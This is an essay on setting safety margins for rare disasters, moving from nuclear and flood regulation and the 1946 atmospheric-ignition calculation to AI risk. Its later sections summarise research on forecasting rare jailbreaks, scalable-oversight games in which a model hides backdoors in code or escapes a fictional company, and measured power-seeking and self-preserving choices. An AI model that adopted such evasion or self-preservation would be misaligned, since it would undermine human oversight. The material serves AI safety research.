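Nuclear regulators mostly fix the probability too. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets the design basis for natural hazards at the severity that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded each year. For discrete events, such as equipment faults, it uses 1 in 100,000. Frazer-Nash Consultancy's *Underpinning the UK Nuclear Design Basis Criterion for Naturally Occurring External Hazards* (2020), written for the regulator, says it would seem logical to hold natural hazards to the same standard or a stricter one, since an earthquake can break many things at once.

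The regulator stopped at 10⁻⁴ because analysts usually fit GEV curves to a few decades of measurements, and estimates of severity become very uncertain beyond that probability. Requiring nuclear plants to withstand the upper limits of some of those estimates might have made them impossible to build. The regulator therefore kept 10⁻⁴ and required a cautious estimate of the severity, typically the 84th percentile, which is a value that analysts are 84% confident is high enough.

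A century of data at one exceedance a year would reduce the standard error of ξ to 0.1. If the best estimate of ξ were zero, the right-hand column of the Hoek van Holland table would then be roughly the 84th percentile. Using that percentile as the cautious level, the 1 in 10,000 level would be almost 7 metres, well above the best estimate of 5.78 metres for an event ten times rarer. The same caution at 1 in 100,000 would raise the level to about 9 metres, and most of that increase would come from uncertainty about ξ. Frazer-Nash Consultancy suggests modelling the physics of each hazard as one way to avoid estimating extreme values from sparse data alone.

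Other countries use different thresholds. Germany uses 10⁻⁵ for earthquakes and 10⁻⁴ for floods, and Finland generally uses 10⁻⁵. Frazer-Nash Consultancy found no clear rationale for the numbers in the foreign guidance it reviewed.

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) asks its members for a common target no higher than 10⁻⁴ a year, estimated at a confidence level above the median. Where nobody can calculate a hazard's probability with acceptable certainty, WENRA's *Guidance Document Issue T* (2015) requires the operator to choose an event and justify that it gives an equivalent level of safety, using expert judgement, comparisons of different models or an estimate of the worst credible event. It is hard to see how anyone could show equivalence to a probability they cannot calculate. WENRA keeps the old method as a check by requiring the design basis to exceed the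 historical extremes by a sufficient margin.

In the United States, the NRC issued Part 53, a set of licensing rules for any type of reactor, in March 2026. Part 53 is optional and took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Section 53.510, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Siting Requirements*, requires applicants to assess the hazards at their site and derive a design-basis level for each. It does not mention the most severe event historically reported. The frequencies and magnitudes must account for "uncertainties and variabilities in data, models, and methods", which is broader than Criterion 2, whose margin covers only faults in the data. But section 53.510 sets no exceedance probability, so two applicants could both comply and design for quite different floods.

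### Forecasting a language model's worst response

All these rules depend on daily measurements, including on days when nothing goes wrong. A language model's response either contains instructions for making a poison or doesn't, so a test without failures seems to leave nothing to extrapolate from. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a substitute for the water level that can be measured even when no failure occurs. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

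Jones and colleagues use the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still produce a harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. This probability varies continuously, so a developer can see how close each query came to causing a failure even if none did.

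The forecast then follows Wemelsfelder's procedure. For each test query, the researchers convert the elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads probabilities over the whole number line. For each score, they plot the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. They then fit a straight line through the points for the ten highest scores and extend it. In extreme value theory, this amounts to assuming that ξ is zero for the score. They call the procedure the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution of maxima when ξ is zero.

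A straight line on this scale means that the logarithm of p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk to three fifths of its size, so the forecast is 10^(−1.8), or 1.6%, for 10,000 queries and 10^(−1.08), or about 8%, for 100,000. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries, sampled one answer to each and seen no failure would learn from this forecast that the next 100,000 would probably include a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards) that works about 8% of the time.

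Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers tested 100, 500 or 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword. They also forecast how many queries would pass a set threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer if each query is asked once. That chance can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. For example, a million queries with a one-in-a-million chance each give a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer.

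The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the estimate is off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

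Concentrating on the tail clearly helps, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors were small. The method's forecasts were too low, which is the unsafe direction, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

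The forecasts were more accurate where the probabilities were larger. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted how many contained a keyword for the substance. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that tell a model its role) and forecast the highest probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. The average error in those forecasts was 0.06.

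### Later tests

Angell, Singhal and colleagues obtained good forecasts from a different set of harmful requests (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026). They split 7,725 queries at random, used 30% to estimate the tail, and reliably predicted the chance that the worst of the others would exceed various levels of harm. The test was easy, though, because the larger set was little more than twice the size of the smaller one. The queries were also 25 paraphrases each of 309 requests, so a random split would put versions of nearly every request in both sets.

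Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) report less encouraging results in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They took real user prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The Gumbel-tail forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of 2,050 others, even though that was only about eight times as many prompts.

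Their analysis explains both sets of results. Random variation in the test queries tends to make the forecast slightly too high, which fits the cautious errors Jones and colleagues found. If the tail is heavier than the straight line implies, the forecast is too low. It can be far too low when users send a rare kind of input that the test missed, the same problem van Dantzig had with unusual storms. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model must keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts are specially optimised attacks. A deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one attack, but a test of 44 has an 87% chance of containing none, and a line fitted only to ordinary prompts can't predict what the attacks will do.

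To make the forecasts more accurate, they fine-tuned the model so that the forecast from a small test matched the worst cases in a larger set. This reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold in the password game, and a gentler version of the training reduced it 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts. The models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. They warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer.

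### What the forecast assumes

Such a forecast applies to only one model. Training can easily change the tail. In Schwarzer and Niekum's training, 200 steps were enough to bring the worst scores much closer to the line while the model still answered normally. A developer who updates a model therefore has to measure the tail again, and can't reuse the old line for a more capable successor.

The test queries must also come from the same distribution as the queries the deployed system receives. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing them from past usage or a small trial release. They did not test what happens when the distributions differ, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. Even a close match on ordinary queries is not enough. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in the extreme tail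 if the deployment is large enough.

Finally, the method requires someone to name the failure in advance and find a way to score it. Jones and colleagues could do this for a known chemical because they knew which words a useful answer would contain, but they had no such list for harms nobody had thought of. The score also measures how likely a response is, and its highest possible value corresponds to a query that produces the response every time. The line through the ten highest scores would be the same whether the response led to one failed experiment in a garage or to thousands of deaths.

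## Calculating an upper limit from theory

Forecasts of rare floods and rare model responses both start from measurements. Theory can sometimes set a margin without any record, if the laws of nature limit how bad the worst case can be. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, needed such a limit because they had to know before the first explosion whether it could end life on Earth.

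### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, as Wiescher and Langanke recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024). The bomb splits heavy nuclei, and the heat might make light nuclei in the air fuse, which also releases energy. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause another, the reaction could spread around the planet. The main worry was nitrogen nuclei fusing with each other, though Wiescher and Langanke note that the scientists also considered nitrogen fusing with the hydrogen in water vapour.

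Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, later said that physicists knew a nuclear bomb could not ignite the atmosphere before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945 (Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a Los Alamos report in August 1946.

They reasoned that the reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. The gain per second for each nitrogen nucleus is

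½ × n × σv × Q,

where n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a given volume, v is their speed relative to each other, σ is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, and Q is the energy that one fusion releases. The half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei.

Nobody had measured σ for two nitrogen nuclei. The authors therefore adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever they were unsure:

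- They assumed that any two nuclei that touched with enough energy would fuse. In one version of the calculation they dropped even the condition about energy.
- They gave every fusion the energy of the most powerful reaction they thought at all common, 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV).
- They assumed that all this energy stayed where the fusion released it and heated the air there.
- They left out cooling effects that they could not calculate with confidence.

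They understood the main energy loss much better. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away when nuclei deflect them. Air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calls the ratio of energy losses to energy gains the "safety factor". This resembles an engineer's safety factor, with the loss as the capacity and the gain as the load. If it were below 1, the reaction could sustain itself. At lower temperatures the losses are thousands of times larger than the gains, but the factor falls as the air gets hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at slightly above 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. The paper describes this as the only disquieting feature of its results.

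No bomb could approach that temperature over a large enough volume. The helium nuclei that carry much of the fusion energy travel about 57 metres through air, so they would escape from a smaller ball of hot air. A ball with a radius of 57 metres contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. Heating only the nuclei to 10 MeV would take the energy from completely fissioning about 1,200 tonnes of uranium or plutonium. The authors thought that at most 1% of a bomb's energy would heat the nuclei, which raises the requirement to about 120,000 tonnes. The Trinity bomb fissioned roughly one kilogram. They argued that even a bomb of the required size would fail, because radiation leaving so large a ball would collide with hot electrons and carry off still more energy.

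A factor of 1.6 is only slightly above the 1.5 that US rules require for airliners, but Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated it after setting each uncertain quantity to its most dangerous value. The airliner's factor also has to cover errors in the estimates. Later measurements suggest that the target area of nitrogen nuclei is at most half what they assumed, which by itself would double the factor.

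The report still could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning", and it warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole world. It called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, had raised a similar worry a few months earlier, before a planned underwater test. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he doubted that anyone had enough imagination to foresee what might happen so far into new territory.

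Later work confirmed the conclusion. According to Inside Science, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory reported in the 1970s that extremely conservative calculations had shown such a reaction to be completely impossible in the air or the sea. In 1979 two Livermore scientists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated that such a reaction in the oceans would require about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the oceans contain, and a 20-million-megaton bomb. This is about as informative as a safety margin can be, because it gives both the point of failure and the distance to it, and nobody had to observe a failure to calculate them.

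### The reaction that the designers left out

Los Alamos got a much simpler prediction badly wrong eight years after its 1946 report. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

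The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, which fuses easily, and treated lithium-7 as almost inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons also broke up the lithium-7, producing more tritium. The designers understood the general theory, but their model left out this reaction, which turned out to matter most.

A 50% margin over the highest prediction would have covered 12 megatons, which was still too little. The 1946 policy of exaggerating the danger would probably have worked better. The designers knew that the bomb contained lithium-7, and under that policy they would have assumed that all of it reacted. Instead they made a best estimate, as is normal in weapon design, and people downwind depended on it as if it were an upper limit.

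### The most rain that can fall

Dam engineers have also relied on a supposed physical limit. When a large dam's failure would kill many people, American engineers have long designed it for the flood that would follow the "probable maximum precipitation". That precipitation is traditionally defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible for a given duration, area, place and time of year. If engineers could calculate it exactly, the chance of more rain than that would be zero.

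In practice, hydrologists start from the largest storms on record in the region, treat them as if they had occurred over the river basin above the dam, and scale up their rainfall to match the most moisture the air could hold. Suppose a storm dropped 400 millimetres of rain from air that held 50 millimetres of water, and the air in that region can hold at most 70. The estimate is then 400 × 70/50, or 560 millimetres. The scaling is based on physics, but the efficiency with which a storm turns moisture into rain comes from the recorded storms, and the greatest possible moisture usually comes from humidity records. The result is therefore closer to the worst event on record multiplied by a margin, here 1.4, than to a limit derived from theory.

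In 2024, a committee of the US National Academies recommended redefining probable maximum precipitation as a depth of precipitation with an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded, for a specified climate period. The old definition assumed a ceiling that nobody could verify, and it gave dam owners no probability that the estimate would be exceeded. It also did not account for climate change. Air holds about 7% more water for each degree of warming, so two degrees would raise the 560 millimetres in the example to about 640. The new definition allows for the estimate being exceeded, but engineers now have to estimate a very small probability. The committee hoped that detailed climate models could eventually simulate enough years of weather to do this.

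### The chance that the argument is wrong

A theoretical limit is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord and colleagues turn this remark into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument holds. Suppose this is one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. Suppose also that one in a thousand arguments as good as this one has a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe if this one is flawed is one in a thousand. The case where the argument holds still contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the overall chance, but the case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. The overall chance is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

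Making the reported figure smaller would hardly change the overall chance of disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. With the same assumptions about flaws, 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻⁹ both give an overall chance of about one in a million.

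An estimate that one argument in a thousand fails is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on getting them right. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating. The Castle Bravo nuclear test is their example of a wrong model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

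Their main case is the LHC, but they also examine an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. Its safety report drew on an analysis that put the chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. The argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same kind for billions of years. But people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. They put the chance below 10⁻¹² a year, so the original limit was still correct despite the flaw.

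The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), which nobody knows how to estimate. The table keeps the reported risk at one in a billion and varies the other two inputs.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
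| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 million |

Someone who thinks colliders are almost certainly harmless, whatever the quality of the safety report, will choose the third row and worry little, but Ord and colleagues reply that such confidence needs its own argument. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC, and the chance of a flaw were as low as 1 in 10,000, then P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They could not find a plausible set of numbers that met that limit on expected deaths without substantial further argument.

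They answer several other objections. Uncertainty about an argument can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. The formula doesn't rule out dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that to be safe. There is no known way for a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it looks equally dangerous and the two risks cancel. Even if their own argument has only a 10% chance of being right, the estimate in the first example still rises from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

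An engineer can reduce the second term by finding separate arguments for the same conclusion. The LHC's defenders had three: that black holes would evaporate, that any stable enough to survive would keep an electric charge and so be detectable in nature, and that dangerous neutral ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed and the flaws were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. The 1946 report also gave three arguments: that the reaction would lose more energy than it gained, that no bomb could heat enough air, and that scattered radiation would quench the reaction anyway. But these arguments shared much of the same physics, so a single mistake could have weakened all three, and multiplying their chances of failure would be too optimistic.

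### A Compton constant for AI

*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (The Guardian, 2025) reports that Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies to make a calculation like the one before Trinity. They would calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligence, an AI better than people at everything. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said. He hoped that agreement between several companies' figures would create the political will for global safety rules.

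The Compton constant is named after Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported him as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Later retellings changed the number. The Guardian gives one in three million, 9 times lower than Buck's figure, and Tegmark's paper gives three in 100,000, 10 times higher. Bethe denied that there had ever been such a probability. In a letter quoted by Inside Science, he wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities" because it is simply impossible. The 1946 report doesn't contain a probability of disaster either, only a safety factor, the ratio of losses to gains, which is therefore the best-documented precedent for the constant.

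Tegmark's version comes from a model of "scalable oversight", the idea that weaker AI systems that people trust can supervise stronger ones that they don't. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat this as a game between a Guard and a stronger Houdini that tries to get past it. They give each language model one score as a Guard and another as a Houdini, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The Guard's chance of winning is

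1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G and H are the two players' scores in that game. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a Guard 400 points behind has a chance of 1 in 11, or 9%.

The researchers then compared these scores with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off when extra intelligence no longer helps. They found this pattern in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, then moved on to four games meant to resemble oversight.

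| Game | Houdini's aim | What happened with more capable models | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid exposure as the one killer among five villagers | Both sides improved, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Win over a judge | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious flaw in a working program | Both sides improved, Houdini faster | 10.0% |
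| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Guards improved, Houdini barely changed | 9.4% |

The last column allows for nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then counts as trusted and supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so their chances of success are multiplied together. Suppose that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability. Overseeing a model 400 points stronger in one step then succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. Three steps do slightly worse than two. Without the Guard's advantage, splitting the task into two steps lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

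### What the 90% rests on

Tegmark told The Guardian that he had found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. This is close to the failure rates in Backdoor Code and Wargames. Oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in Debate, which would give a probability of about 48%, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, so the Debate result is hardly evidence of successful oversight.

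The inputs are much weaker than those of 1946. In Wargames, a third language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, tells the story and decides whether the AI has escaped. It repeatedly invented the same scientist for the AI to manipulate, Dr. Anya Sharma, who appears in 12% of the transcripts. Succeeding in a story is also very different from escaping a real company. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis were no better at hiding a working flaw from the Guard, and won more often only because more of their flawed programs worked. The curve therefore measures programming skill more than deception. The models deceived because the researchers told them to. Some of them, such as GPT-4o, are also far weaker than today's models, let alone a superintelligence.

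Engels and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call their work a first small step. They ran only single steps of oversight and calculated the rest, assuming that the steps are independent and that the fitted lines continue without levelling off. The gap of 400 points is an illustration, not a forecast of the gap developers will face.

Under the formula from Ord and colleagues, such a result leaves the overall chance of losing control very uncertain. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of describing real oversight adequately and, if it does, the chance of losing control is 90%. The first term is then 9%. The second is the 90% chance that the model is inadequate, multiplied by an unknown probability, so the overall chance can be anywhere from 9% to 99%. A flaw in the collider argument could only raise a tiny estimate, but a flaw in this model could move the answer a long way in either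 direction.

That doesn't make the danger negligible. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. The probabilities that people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so the usual objection to acting on tiny probabilities of enormous disasters, that it would justify forbidding almost anything, does not apply. Engels and colleagues cite estimates of about 10 to 20% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a negligible probability from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Such numbers can justify precautions. But physicists who checked the case for atmospheric ignition reached the same answer, whereas experts on AI disagree about whether the risk is large or negligible.

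Even a reliable Compton constant would describe only one attempt at control. If companies repeat the attempt and any failure is permanent, Engels and colleagues calculate a half-life, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to 50%. With one attempt a year, a 10% chance of failure per attempt gives a half-life of 6.6 years, and a 1% chance gives 69 years. A chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, which they cite as the American limit for reactor core damage, would give about 6,900 years.

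### What would do the work of nuclear physics

The 1946 calculation was possible because air contains few kinds of nuclei, which could be checked one by one to find the most dangerous reaction. Nobody has a similar list of the ways people could lose control of an AI, so Bridgman's doubt about human imagination applies more strongly to AI than it did to nitrogen.

Physicists could also calculate an upper limit on each ingredient's contribution, since one fusion releases a fixed amount of energy and a nucleus has a known size. But no known law limits how much harm one persuasive message or one undiscovered software flaw can lead to. Elo scores don't provide such a limit, because they only compare players with each other and have no maximum. Physics does limit how much computation a given amount of energy can support, but that limit is too high to help a designer, just as knowing the total amount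 of water on Earth doesn't help an engineer decide how much rainfall a dam should withstand.

The losses matter as much as the gains. Hot air radiates energy without any safeguard, and nitrogen cannot adapt to prevent this. In AI control, human developers have to build the Guard, and a capable Houdini may study it and adapt. A theory of AI control would have to prove that some check holds against every strategy open to the system, including those nobody has thought of.

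Theory can prove upper limits for very restricted systems. An AI that can only answer yes or no to twenty questions can send one of about a million different messages, however intelligent it is. This restriction limits what the AI can communicate, but not what people might do after reading the answers, and it removes most of the AI's usefulness.

Engels and colleagues want to replace their games with more realistic tests of oversight. This would improve the estimate, but developers would still have to extend the curves from existing models to models that nobody has built. Wemelsfelder did the same kind of thing when he extended his line beyond fifty years of tides. A Compton constant calculated this way would be a statistical extrapolation, without the physical limit that made the 1946 argument so strong.

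## Designing against accidents chosen by judgement

The designers of the first American power reactors, in the 1950s, had no record of serious accidents and no theory that limited how bad one could be. Congress wanted an estimate anyway, and in 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that about 3,400 people could die if a reactor lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment (the sealed building around the reactor) failed. Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, writes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021) that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts on how likely such an accident was. The AEC settled on about one in a million per reactor-year and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

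Regulators picked a severe accident by judgement and required each plant to cope with it, because engineers can't use a poll of experts to work out how strong to make a building.

### The maximum credible accident

They called it the "maximum credible accident". Parillo (2019), in *10 CFR 2.802 Petition for rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria*, a petition by an NRC engineer, defines this as the accident whose radiation exposure of the public no other credible accident in the plant's lifetime would exceed. In the 1950s each applicant chose its own version and proposed its own dose limit. The AEC standardised the calculation in 1962, in a siting rule that FindLaw reproduces:

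1. Assume an accident at least as hazardous as any credible one. In practice this meant that much of the core melts and releases radioactive material into the containment.
2. Assume that the containment stays intact and leaks only at its expected rate.
3. Use the local weather to work out the dose at various distances.
4. Draw the plant's boundary so that a person standing there for the first two hours would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid.

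For comparison, nuclear workers may receive 5 rem a year. The 25 rem came from advice on a once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose for such workers. Parillo calls the 300 rem somewhat arbitrary, since the standards of the time implied 150. Both figures were reference values for comparing sites, and according to a footnote to the rule, neither is an acceptable emergency dose for the public.

Only the first step is pessimistic in the same way as the 1946 calculation on igniting the atmosphere. The second assumes that the most important barrier works. The AEC knew this. One of its officials, Robert Loewenstein, told Congress in 1961 that larger accidents were theoretically possible, and that the AEC therefore also wanted reactors to be some distance from cities. Another, Clifford Beck, explained that the real basis for this distance was a release with no containment, which would give people at the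 city's edge a dose that kills half of those exposed. The AEC's 1961 draft said that the number of deaths should not be catastrophic even in an accident "not normally considered credible". Several commenters objected to the wording, and the AEC dropped it from the final rule but kept the distance.

The AEC also considered an accident worse than the official one, and protected against it with a measure that did not depend on any equipment working. Its expert advisers opposed putting any numbers in the rule because they feared that applicants would become less alert to unforeseen dangers.

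Regulators later extended the approach to a set of "design-basis accidents", each of which tests particular safety systems. Nourbakhsh, in *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions*, describes them as events that nobody expects during a plant's life, but that must not cause radiation doses outside the plant that exceed the limits. The best known is the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. Designers assume that conditions are unfavourable and that one piece of active safety equipment, such as a pump, fails when needed. A plant that needs one emergency pump must therefore have at least two. Designers normally assume only one such failure, so the analysis does not cover two pumps failing together.

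### The molten core

The method depended on the containment. In the mid-1960s, utilities were ordering larger plants, some of 1,000 megawatts or more, although operating experience was limited to about 200. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) notes that manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. In 1966, while reviewing two proposed plants, experts realised that the core of a reactor this large might melt through its steel vessel and then through the containment. They nicknamed this the "China syndrome", after a joke about where the molten fuel would end up.

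Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later described how much this changed. Until then, experts had counted on the containment to prevent any consequences from even the worst accident. Now they had to argue that a catastrophe was possible but too improbable to worry about.

Some of the AEC's advisers wanted stronger containments and more varied safety systems. General Electric preferred to make the emergency cooling so reliable that designers would not have to plan for a meltdown. In 1967 an AEC task force largely agreed with General Electric. It judged a meltdown improbable but conceded that the containment could fail if the emergency cooling did. The AEC's 1965 draft of the General Design Criteria had required the containment to hold even if the emergency cooling failed completely, but the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin" for such a failure. An industry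 association declared that "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur."

There was little evidence for this confidence, because engineers had hardly tested emergency cooling. When researchers in Idaho tested it in 1970 and 1971, on a model core 9 inches long, about 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. A real core is 12 feet long and the model differed from it in other ways, so the result didn't show that real systems would fail. But it surprised the researchers and cast doubt on the methods analysts used to predict what would happen in a real accident.

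Meanwhile, the siting rule still assumed that the core would melt and the containment would stay intact, although experts now knew that in a large reactor a melted core might destroy the containment.

### Putting a number on "credible"

Calling an accident "not credible" is a claim about probability without a number. When people began to give numbers, they disagreed enormously. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's advisers, asked what would happen if the reactor's shutdown system failed during a routine disturbance. Such disturbances happened about once a year at each plant, and he estimated that the shutdown system failed about once in a thousand attempts. With 1,000 reactors, that would mean one such accident a year. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while AEC staff used a shutdown failure rate of one in a thousand, about 400 billion times higher.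 Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities".

Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards gives too low an estimate when a shared cause can disable them all. If five safeguards each fail once in a thousand attempts, and the failures are independent, all five fail together once in a quadrillion attempts. But if a shared manufacturing defect disables all five once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of total failure is at least 1 in 10,000, and adding more safeguards of the same kind won't bring it below that. Epler's estimate allowed for such common causes, one of which had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

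The dispute led AEC staff to set an informal goal of one in a million a year per reactor for a major accident, and one in ten million for any single way of causing it. Nourbakhsh also reports that "credible" has meant more frequent than one in a million a year. This made the word more precise but no easier to apply, because operators could not check the estimates from experience. A thousand reactors would have a one-in-ten-million accident about once in 10,000 years.

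In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to calculate the risk. Its leaders hoped that his Reactor Safety Study would reassure the public. His team used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the failures of individual valves, pumps and power supplies, and combined the failure rates of these parts. In May 1973, before doing much of this work, Rasmussen roughly estimated for the AEC's leaders that the chance of a meltdown with serious health effects was one in a million.

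In a draft published in 1974, his team estimated the overall chance of an accident at about 1 in 17,000, roughly 60 times the one in a million that the AEC had expected for a meltdown. But the team found that the consequences would usually be small. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common causes rather than the large accidents that designers had concentrated on. Critics attacked the final version of 1975 for incomplete data, faulty calculations and misleading comparisons with better-known risks. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary.

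### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The instruments did not show clearly what was happening. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and cut its flow to a trickle. About half the core melted.

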